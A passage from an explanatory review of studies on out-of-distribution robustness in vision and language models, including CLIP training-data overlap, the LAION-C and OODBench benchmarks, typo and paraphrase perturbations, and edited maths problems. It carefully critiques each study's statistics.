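OODSelect looks for failures, so it is bound to find some if they exist, and the size of the subset can exaggerate how common they are. Let $Z_j$ be 1 if a model is right about image $j$ and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the probit scale, the covariance across models is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathrm{acc}_P,\, \mathrm{acc}_Q^{\,s}\big) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j:\,s_j = 1} \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathrm{acc}_P,\, Z_j\big),$$

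which is the average of the values for the individual images. Suppose a test set has 100 images, 20 with a covariance of $-3$ and 80 with a covariance of $+1$, in arbitrary units. The average over the full set is $+0.2$. A subset with all 20 of the negative images and 59 of the positive ones has a total of $-1$, so its covariance is negative. It contains 79% of the test set, but better models do better on most of the images in it. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore not the share of images on which better models do worse, which could be much smaller.

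Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used several controls to address the charge of cherry-picking. They used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to choose settings and 20% to measure the correlations in the table. A chance pattern in the first group of models would be unlikely to recur in the last. When they also ensured that no family of networks appeared in both the selection and the final test, the reversals became weaker but did not disappear. Random subsets of the images, by contrast, had strongly positive correlations at all but the smallest sizes.

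These controls are good evidence that the reversals aren't accidents of the particular models, but they don't remove the problem with size, because the researchers held out models, not images. The preprint's abstract says that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. The abstract in the conference proceedings says only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

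Mislabelled images could also produce a reversal. If an X-ray with a visible abnormality is labelled "no finding", a good model will be marked wrong and a poor one may be marked right. To test this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the images that models most often got wrong. Correlations on these were usually near zero, although they reached $-0.44$ for some sizes of the X-ray subset. OODSelect's subsets of the same sizes had correlations of about $-0.98$, so difficult or mislabelled images probably explain only part of the effect.

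Tests with vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the task, also count against mislabelling as the main cause. If the selected images mostly had wrong labels, vision-language models that did better on the ordinary data should do worse on them too. But the correlations between performance on the two were positive in all five image data sets tested, from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for the tissue slides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show such models are robust to spurious features. The models hadn't trained specifically on the ordinary data, so both sets of images may have been equally new to them, or the models may have seen both on the web.

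## What counts as out of distribution for models trained on the web

Whether test images are out of distribution depends on the model's training data. ImageNet contains few blurred photographs, so blurred test images are out of distribution for a network trained on it. CLIP and similar models train on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, many of them blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. If such a model does well on blurred photographs, it may have learned from blurred training images rather than generalised from sharp ones.

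Most attempts to separate these explanations use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Researchers can search it and retrain a model on part of it, which they can't do with the private collections of many companies.

### Near copies and familiar styles

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for overlap between the web dataset LAION-400M and several ImageNet test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes. They found that LAION-400M contains near copies of 3.1% of the sketches, while ImageNet's own training set contains near copies of 0.04%. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches that had no similar image in LAION-400M and up to 69% of those with near copies there.

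This difference alone doesn't prove that the copies helped, because people may draw easily recognised objects more often. They therefore removed the similar images and retrained CLIP. Let $s(t,x)$ be the similarity between a test image $t$ and a training image $x$, measured as the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings. They deleted $x$ if, for any test sketch $t$,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z).$$

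Removing 8.3 million of the 201 million images in a CLIP model's training set left data no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet's training photographs are. This lowered the model's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Networks trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14% on the sketches, so close matches explain only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

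However, the procedure left many less similar sketches in place. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art, still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned collection. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to recognise natural photographs and renditions, and used the classifiers to extract 57 million natural photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, then trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

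| Training data (57 million images each) | Natural photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were filtered out of its training data. The remaining accuracy of 17.8% may be slightly too high, because the classifier used for filtering was set to be right about 98% of the images it accepted as natural. Roughly a million of the 57 million accepted images may therefore have been something else.

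Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment shows that CLIP's high scores on sketches and paintings depend heavily on those styles being in its training data. But their conclusion that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is too strong. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. The network trained only on natural photographs also had the same effective robustness as ordinary CLIP on natural shifts, such as objects seen from unusual viewpoints.

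The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs examples of a style to do well on it, but not near copies of the test pictures. It might, for instance, recognise a sketched dog after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of cats but no sketches of dogs, which would be a real though limited form of generalisation. Neither study establishes this, because the first left some sketches of dogs in the data and the second removed sketches of every kind. The networks were also small by current standards, although the relative loss from removing renditions was stable between 4 million and 57 million training images.

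### Distortions designed to be new

Instead of filtering the training data, a tester can make images that are unlikely to be in it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six artificial distortions for this purpose, each at five strengths:

- **Mosaic:** a program divides the photograph into a grid and replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched:** random regions move sideways, and the red, green and blue parts of the image no longer line up.
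- **Vertical lines:** short, roughly vertical strokes redraw the picture in its original colours.
- **Geometric shapes:** between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other shapes cover the photograph.
- **Stickers:** between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover it.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** the cells of a 14-by-14 grid become alternately lighter and darker.

They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broader classes, such as bird, boat and chair, and chose 273 photographs for each. Applying six distortions to each photograph at five strengths gives 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models on these images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample.

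LAION-C offers three kinds of evidence that its images are further from web data than those in ImageNet-C, the older corruption benchmark. A search of LAION for terms related to ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up images with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression. Models also performed much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

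To calculate the FID, one passes both collections through a network, here one trained with CLIP's method, and fits a normal distribution to each set of features. If the means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the covariance matrices are $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

This supports the claim that LAION-C is less typical of the web, but it can't show that the web data contain nothing similar. Suppose a single feature is 1 for mosaics and 0 for all other images, and the test set contains only mosaics. If the training set has no mosaics, the distance is 1. If 1% of the training images are mosaics, the squared difference in means is $0.99^2 = 0.9801$ and the covariance term is 0.0099, for a total of 0.99. The distance hardly changes, even though a training set of 400 million images would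 include 4 million mosaics.

The possibility is realistic because photographic mosaics and "glitch art" are established styles, and Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a publicly available program. They argue that their version is more intense than earlier ones, which is plausible at the higher strengths. A more direct test would be to remove mosaics and glitch art from LAION, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions, and measure how much accuracy a retrained model loses.

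### Difficulty as a sign of novelty

The argument from difficulty is the weakest of the three. A model may score low on a test set because the images are new to it, or because they are hard for anyone. Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged current models, and set the highest strength so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than chance. LAION-C was therefore bound to be hard, whether or not similar images were in the training data. Using the low scores as evidence that models generalise poorly to new images would be circular.

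Strong distortions may also destroy an image's content, in which case a wrong answer isn't a failure of robustness. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on distorted training photographs. If the model could learn to label the test images, they must still contain information about the right answer. The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment in which 19 people gave 11,400 judgements. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The practice rounds used other distortions so that people couldn't learn the test distortions.

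The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. The "best model" column shows the highest score on each distortion among the models whose detailed results the paper lists.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Fine-tuned model, before | Fine-tuned model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
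| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Fine-tuning answers the objection for most of the distortions. At the highest strength of vertical lines, for example, it raised the model's accuracy from 19% to 90%, so plenty of information remained. For stickers at the highest strength, accuracy after fine-tuning was only 14%, where guessing would give 6%. The patches there hide about 92% of the object. (The paper's averages for stickers and geometric shapes don't match its own results for the separate strengths, so those two rows are less certain.)

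But a model can also get information about the label from outside the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify heavily covered objects from the remaining background. If only a strip of sky is visible and the model answers "bird", it may be right, but a human labeller couldn't confirm that from the visible part of the picture. By the standard of the labelling oracle, the correct label for the covered picture is then $\bot$.

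The human results partly answer the worry that the distortions destroy a picture's content. At the highest strength of vertical lines, people beat every model, so the content must have survived and the models failed to use it. When people also fail, it is unclear whether the model should have succeeded. The time limit makes the human scores a low estimate of what people could recognise, so some of the pictures they failed on may be legible to someone who studies them. The human results don't address the circularity, because how well people recognise a distorted boat has no bearing on how often such pictures appear on the web.

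Overall, the best model, a large network called EVA-G, scored 67.5%, while the average person scored 47.0%. The best human scores on each distortion, which didn't all come from the same person, averaged 55.2%. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming people.

This is fair as a summary of the scores, but the lead comes entirely from half of the test. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, EVA-G trailed the best people by 6 points on average, though a related model, EVA02, trailed by less than 1. On the other three distortions, EVA-G led by 31 points. Two of these cover the object, which is where background clues are most likely to help. The models also tended to fail on different pictures from people. Li and colleagues measured this with

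$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, then $p_e = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. The values of $\kappa$ were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, where 1 would mean that people and models failed on exactly the same pictures.

LAION-C is still useful as a harder test, but it doesn't invalidate ImageNet-C. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that both benchmarks ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

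### A statistical case for unseen data

Researchers can't search the training data of most commercial models, but Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, try to show statistically that their test data are out of distribution for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an everyday photograph or street scene contains a bicycle. Half of the questions ask whether the object is absent, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

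One paper counts a pair of an image and an object as OOD if the object isn't part of the main scene or has an unusual form. It uses CLIP and BLIP-2, another image-and-text model, to score how well each object's name fits the image. A pair goes into the hard set if both scores are low and into the simple set if only one is. People then check samples of the result.

Their theoretical justification is that a perfectly trained model of this type gives image $x$ and description $c$ the score

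$$f^*(x,c) = \tau \ln \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} + b(x),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant and $b(x)$ depends only on the image. The score is high when the image makes the description much more likely than usual. But $p$ here is the training distribution itself. A small bicycle at the edge of a street scene may get a low score even if the training data contain thousands of similar scenes. A low score therefore shows that the image gives weak evidence for the object, not that the pair is out of distribution.

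The main statistical evidence comes from 50 open models whose developers list their training data, which includes photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. Lin and colleagues applied their selection rule to COCO's training photographs, then checked whether any of a model's training text mentioned the selected object in the selected photograph. For 49 of the 50 models, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of object-photograph pairs mentioned was at most 5%. They infer with 95% confidence that at least 89% of comparable models would meet this criterion. Only 27 of the 50 models met a stricter criterion of 2%, which implies, at the same confidence, that at least 39% of comparable models would meet it.

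These bounds treat the models as independent, but the models belong to only 14 families, whose members often share training data. The check has a larger problem: even if no caption mentions the bicycle in one photograph, the model may still have learned from many other images whose captions mention bicycles.

The models had trained on COCO's training photographs, whereas the benchmark uses its validation photographs. Lin and colleagues show that the pairs selected from each have nearly the same distribution. So the COCO part of the benchmark closely resembles images that the models saw in training, and only the objects' names were missing. This part may be a good test of whether models notice minor objects, but it isn't evidence of a new distribution in the usual sense.

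Lin and colleagues again treat difficulty as the sign of novelty when they test closed models. GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the ordinary questions correctly, 73.4% of the simple OOD questions and 65.1% of the hard ones. Gemini scored 91.1%, 71.8% and 63.5%. These drops resemble those of open models, and Lin and colleagues take them as evidence that the data are OOD for closed models too. But they had selected the questions because two other models gave the objects low scores. They also tried one to four scoring models and settled on two, partly because the tested models did worst with two, which they took as a sign that the data were closer to the true OOD distribution.

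Results for newer models give another reason not to equate difficulty with novelty. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 open models, including Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, with 49 kinds of image change. On a benchmark of mostly visual questions, severe darkening lowered the average accuracy of nine of the models by only 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which looks like a view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1. The largest drop was 34 points, for Molmo2-8B, which lost 48 points when the picture was removed altogether.

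Li and colleagues consider the ImageNet-C corruptions, including glass blur, familiar to web-trained models. If glass blur is familiar, a model can lose substantial accuracy on a mild, familiar distortion, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a distortion is new to the model. If glass blur is rare on the web, finding other blurred pictures in LAION doesn't show that all of ImageNet-C is in distribution.

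Some of the drops in score may not reflect mistakes by the models. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers when they turned pictures upside down, although this would change the correct answer to a question about which object is on top. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 adjustable distortions did at full strength. All 11 models have open weights and at most about 30 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems of 2026 may behave differently.

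## Language models: rewording a question and changing it

Small changes to a photograph usually don't alter what it shows, but changing one word of a written question can reverse the answer. For example, deleting "not" from "Which of these animals does not lay eggs?" makes the correct answer wrong. Testers therefore have to show that their edits didn't change the correct answer before they count a model's responses to edited questions as mistakes.

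### Checking that a question still has the same answer

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether 2,400 multiple-choice questions with word-level edits, the riskiest kind, kept the same answer and the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 agreed with the human experts 94% of the time. It found five failures, all involving words or symbols essential to the question's logic. For example, splitting "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can obscure the relation between two quantities. The five failures came from only two kinds of edit and two of the six benchmarks, so the failure rate for those edits and benchmarks is above the overall 0.2%, but it can't exceed 4% for any one combination of edit and benchmark.

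A judge that checks for the same meaning can be much stricter than one that checks for the same answer. In *perturber*, a software library with 68 kinds of text edit, Tran (2026) had Llama 3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and edited texts. The judge found the same meaning in every pair that differed only in formatting or padding, but in just 74% of pairs with word-level edits. It also tended to reject edits that add a persona or an emotional appeal, even though these don't change the answer to a question like "What is the capital of France". The two studies' edits differ in detail, which may explain part of the gap. Model judges can also be too lenient. This one accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

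### Typos, padding and paraphrase

Brittlebench tests GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with four groups of edits:

- **Word-level edits:** typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and deleted stop words, which are common words such as "the".
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the question.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
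- **Paraphrase:** GPT-4o changes the vocabulary, changes the sentence structure, or rewrites the question freely.

The table shows average accuracy on the original questions, in per cent, followed by the drop in accuracy after each edit, in percentage points. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
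| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 14.8 | −3.2 |

Typos hurt every model, whereas paraphrases made little difference to most of them and even helped some. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really be robust to paraphrase, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in the kind of standard language that models write. The comparison is also uneven because the default settings gave each word a 50% chance of receiving a typo, which is far more typos than most people would leave in a question.

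The paper's summary says that average performance fell by as much as about 21%. Two of the paper's results fit this figure: the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1-8B lost from the quotation-mark edit, and the 21.3 points that Llama 3.3-70B lost on HumanEval, a programming test, averaged over all edits. Neither is typical, but some drops were larger. Qwen3-8B lost up to 45 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when the researchers applied two edits in succession.

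Some of the largest losses may have causes other than misunderstanding the question. The scoring program reads only a letter inside a fixed tag. When the prompt contained worked examples, quotation marks cut Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy to 10.7%, well below chance, so many of its replies probably contained no answer the program could read. On HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Llama 3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% because the model copied the broken words into its program, which then didn't run. HumanEval questions include program text, where a space inside a name matters, and the 2,400 checks of meaning covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks.

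GPT-5's results need particular caution. It ran with minimal reasoning, which probably explains why it scored below Qwen3-32B on the original questions, and Romanou and colleagues describe its results as a lower bound on its performance. Ten different edits, from adding spaces around punctuation to rewriting the sentence, each lowered its score by 3.6 to 5.7 points, while none of the padding edits lowered it by more than 0.8. Such similar losses from such different edits suggest a shared cause, perhaps some difference between runs, rather than ten separate weaknesses.

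More reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In a separate test on Claude Opus 4.5, the three most damaging word-level edits lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% when the model answered directly, and from 93.0% to 90.6% when it first reasoned step by step. Reasoning reduced the loss by only 0.4 points. A model judge also rated the reasoning slightly lower when the question contained such edits.

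### Hard questions and unstable answers

A benchmark score doesn't tell us whether a model always fails the same questions or fails different ones depending on the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting a variance. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, let $D$ be the question, and let $P$ be the version of it. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

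The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty for this model. The second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. The model's brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

Here is an invented example with four questions in four versions.

| | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share correct | Variance across versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
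| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shares in the fifth column have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125, and the variances in the last column average 0.125. The total variance is 0.25, so the brittleness score is 50%. But accuracy is 50% in every version, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the edits had no effect. Tran reports a real case in which replacing words with others that people often confuse with them left every tested model's overall accuracy almost unchanged but changed around fifty of each model's answers.

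Brittleness scores were roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models and above about 25% for the two commercial ones. Each score is a share of the total variance, which may itself be small, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that many answers change. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and answers the other two correctly in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 99%, the total variance is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, and the second term is $0.02 \times 0.25 = 0.005$. The brittleness score is about 50%, as in the table, although only two answers ever change.

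Guessing also raises the score. A model that picks an option at random for every version is equally likely to be right on every question, so with many versions nearly all the variance falls into the second term. More than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came from differences between versions. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign of saturation, meaning that the models have about the same knowledge of the material and now differ mainly in their robustness to wording. But on questions as hard as GPQA's, guessing by the weaker models could produce the same pattern.

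The paper acknowledges another limitation of the split. The researchers asked each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. A question that a model answers correctly half the time, whatever the wording, adds as much to the second term as Questions 2 and 3 do. The brittleness score is therefore an upper limit on the effect of wording. Asking each version several times would allow a three-way split, with the third term measuring variation between identical runs.

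### What changes in a ranking

The ranking of the six open-weight models changed in 63% of cases, where a case is a single edit on one benchmark. Six models form 15 pairs, and a swap in any one of them changes the ranking. Tran describes the result as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which could be misread as a 63% chance that any given pair swaps places.

The rank correlations give a better idea of the size of the changes. Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ models is

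$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moves. If two neighbours among six models swap places, $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, which is only slightly more disruption than one such swap. Typos gave 0.82. Padding with new lines gave 0.63, a substantial reshuffle. So the claim that rankings depend on wording is well supported for padding, but much of the 63% may consist of models with nearly equal scores changing places.

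### Why studies of paraphrase disagree

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions that Llama 3.3-70B had edited by either replacing words with synonyms or keeping the words and changing the syntax, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points, and syntax changes lowered them by 1.6. On SQuAD, where a model has to copy the answer from a passage, exact matches fell by an average of 4.2 points with synonyms and 2.7 with syntax changes. GPT-4o's vocabulary changes in Brittlebench had a much smaller effect, lowering the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and the Qwen 3 models by at most 0.6 points.

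The most likely explanation is that the synonyms removed information. One question in the study is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The editing model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed another option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit", despite instructions to preserve specialist terms. On SQuAD, the instructions also required the model to keep the exact words of the answer, and the losses were smaller.

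The scores also suggest that the edits may have damaged some questions. All 18 models with an original MMLU accuracy above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, whether they had started at 62% or 86%. We would expect similar losses if the edits had damaged roughly the same tenth of the questions for every model, whereas losses caused by each model's own weaknesses might vary more. Testing people on both versions could distinguish these explanations. Until that is done, the result only weakly supports Kostić and colleagues' conclusion that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract linguistic competence.

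They also found that larger models were not consistently more robust. Some of the smallest losses came from models whose original scores were too low to fall much. Llama 3.2-1B, for example, scored 25.7% on the original MMLU questions, about what guessing would give, and lost only 0.9 points.

Average losses also don't show how much damage a well-chosen paraphrase can do. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause mistakes, which gave an estimate closer to worst-case error. They used factual questions that the tested model had already answered correctly, and counted a failure only if DeepSeek-V3 judged the paraphrase equivalent and the tested model then answered wrongly. On one set of simple factual questions, GPT-5 failed 9.9% of the time with a single paraphrase and 26.0% with the worst of five. DeepSeek-R1 failed 38.1% and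 50.3% of the time, respectively.

These rates probably overestimate sensitivity to wording, for two reasons. First, the paraphrasing model was trained against the same judge that later checked its paraphrases. It was rewarded whenever the judge accepted a paraphrase and the answer was wrong, so training favoured changes of meaning that the judge misses. Second, the test includes only questions that the model got right the first time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, whatever the wording. If its first answer is right, the question enters the test, and the chance of at least one mistake in the next five attempts is $1 - (1/2)^5$, or 97%. Repeating the original question five times would show how much of the error rate is unrelated to paraphrasing.

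*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable effect when it paraphrased a model's own reasoning instead of the question. It asked nine models whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be damaged. The models often reasoned that living beings come before property. Neutralising such statements in the reasoning of three Qwen models lowered the share of choices in favour of the person or animal by about 10 to 15 percentage points, whereas paraphrasing them did not. This suggests that the content of the statements mattered more than their wording, but it doesn't show that the models would be equally stable if someone reworded the question.

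### When a small edit changes the answer

The same study also changed the facts. In one scene, a cat jumps from a table onto a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. In a second version, a rubber ball replaces the cat. In a third, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls towards a padded box. GPT-5.6 Sol chose whatever faced the greater physical damage in 69% of its answers about the original scenes, all 40 about the second versions and all 40 about the third. Li and colleagues don't treat either choice as morally correct, so these figures don't measure accuracy, but they show a recent model responding to changes in the facts.

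Mathematics allows a stricter test because every edited problem has a definite answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways, changing as little text as possible. The original method still works after the first edit, which might change only the numbers, but fails after the second, which makes the problem require a harder method. Both edits change the correct answer, so a model that repeats a remembered answer gets both wrong.

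In one problem, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random to speak, and the question is how likely they are to be sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and 10 of them give three neighbours, so the answer is $10/120 = 1/12$. In the harder version, the speakers have an order, and the question is how likely it is that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the middle one must also speak second, which has a probability of $1/3$, so the answer is $1/36$. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for the three sitting together but not for their order, and answered $1/12$.

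The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original problems | Original method still works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

In the middle column, o1-mini gave the new correct answer as often as it had given the old one, so it didn't depend on remembered answers. Some weaker models seemed to benefit from familiarity with the originals. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on problems that came from MATH's training set, but rose slightly, from 24.4% to 26.1%, on those from its test set.

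The drop in the last column is harder to interpret because the second edit also makes the problems more difficult. A model could lose 16 points because it applies an old method where it no longer works, or because the new method is more difficult, and the scores alone don't show which. Misapplying the old method would be a counterpart of excessive invariance in image classifiers.

A model's wrong answer is sometimes the correct answer to the original problem. This was true of 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the harder problems and 13 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171, so excessive invariance in the strict sense is fairly rare. This count misses cases where a model misuses the original method and reaches some other wrong answer, so Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each model by hand. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to this broader kind of memorisation.

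The model o1-mini failed the harder version of 56 problems after solving the original or the easier edit. If memorised methods caused 40% of these failures, they account for about 22 problems, or 8 points of the 16-point drop. However, the 40% comes from 8 cases out of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 61%, or about 4 to 12 points. The estimate also depends on the researchers' judgement of what caused each error.

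A model can also make an error on some attempts at a problem and not on others. The harder version of one problem asked only for the smallest solution, but o1-mini sometimes listed several, as the original problem had required. It answered correctly in 15 of 20 attempts and made this mistake in the other five.

Huang and colleagues also gave models the original problem with its solution before asking the harder version. This corrected 24 of o1-mini's wrong answers but made 24 of its right answers wrong, so its score did not change. They attribute the new errors to the example misleading the model. Some may be random variation, since a model that solves a problem 75% of the time will often get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next, even without an example. The example clearly helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raising its score from 38.7% to 49.5%.

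The newest model in the study dates from December 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The study also barred models from running code, because a simple search program could solve many of the problems. A model that can run code might not use the old method at all.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a more drastic change, replacing a mathematical rule in each problem with a false one and asking the model to apply it. If addition comes before multiplication, for instance, $2 + 3 \times 4$ is 20 instead of 14. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In one example from the paper, the model used the usual order of operations instead of the new one. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and found about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems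 can't explain most of the drop. But an unfamiliar rule is also harder to follow than a familiar one, so it is difficult to say how many errors came from reciting the old rule.

### Gains that shrink far from the training data

Edited problems stay close to an original, but Chen and colleagues also tested what happens as problems become less like the training data. They studied reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model when its final answer to a problem is correct.

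Chen and colleagues first compared training a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH's training problems with training it on the test problems themselves. With reinforcement learning, the model scored 74.0% either way. With supervised training, where the model imitates written solutions, it scored 42.0% after training on the training problems and 64.2% after training on the test problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen test questions are no longer a sufficient test of generalisation. The matching scores may also have a more favourable explanation, which is that reinforcement learning improved general skills that work equally well on both sets. A reward for the final answer gives a model much less to memorise than a written solution does.

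To vary how far the test problems were from the training data, the researchers collected 44,785 problems from mathematics benchmarks and a set of healthcare questions. They used a network to compute an embedding of each problem, then clustered the problems by embedding. They trained the models on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster, sorted the remaining problems into five groups by distance from that centre, and tested the models on 80 problems from each group. The table shows how training changed accuracy, in percentage points.

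| Model | Nearest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on one distribution can harm performance on distant ones. The evidence for harm is weak, because losses of 3.75 and 2.5 points on 80 problems amount to three and two problems. If the trained and untrained versions of a model disagree on 10 of the 80, for example, the standard error of the change is about $\sqrt{10}/80$, or 4 points, so these results would be quite compatible with no true change.

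There is stronger evidence that the gains shrink with distance. Five unrelated numbers would fall in exactly this order only 1 time in 120. Both models show this order, but they aren't independent tests because they answered the same problems. It is less clear that distance itself is the cause. The farthest group may contain harder problems, or more healthcare questions, on which practice in mathematics would help little. Comparing groups of equal difficulty within a single subject would be a fairer test.

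## Whether the two properties go together

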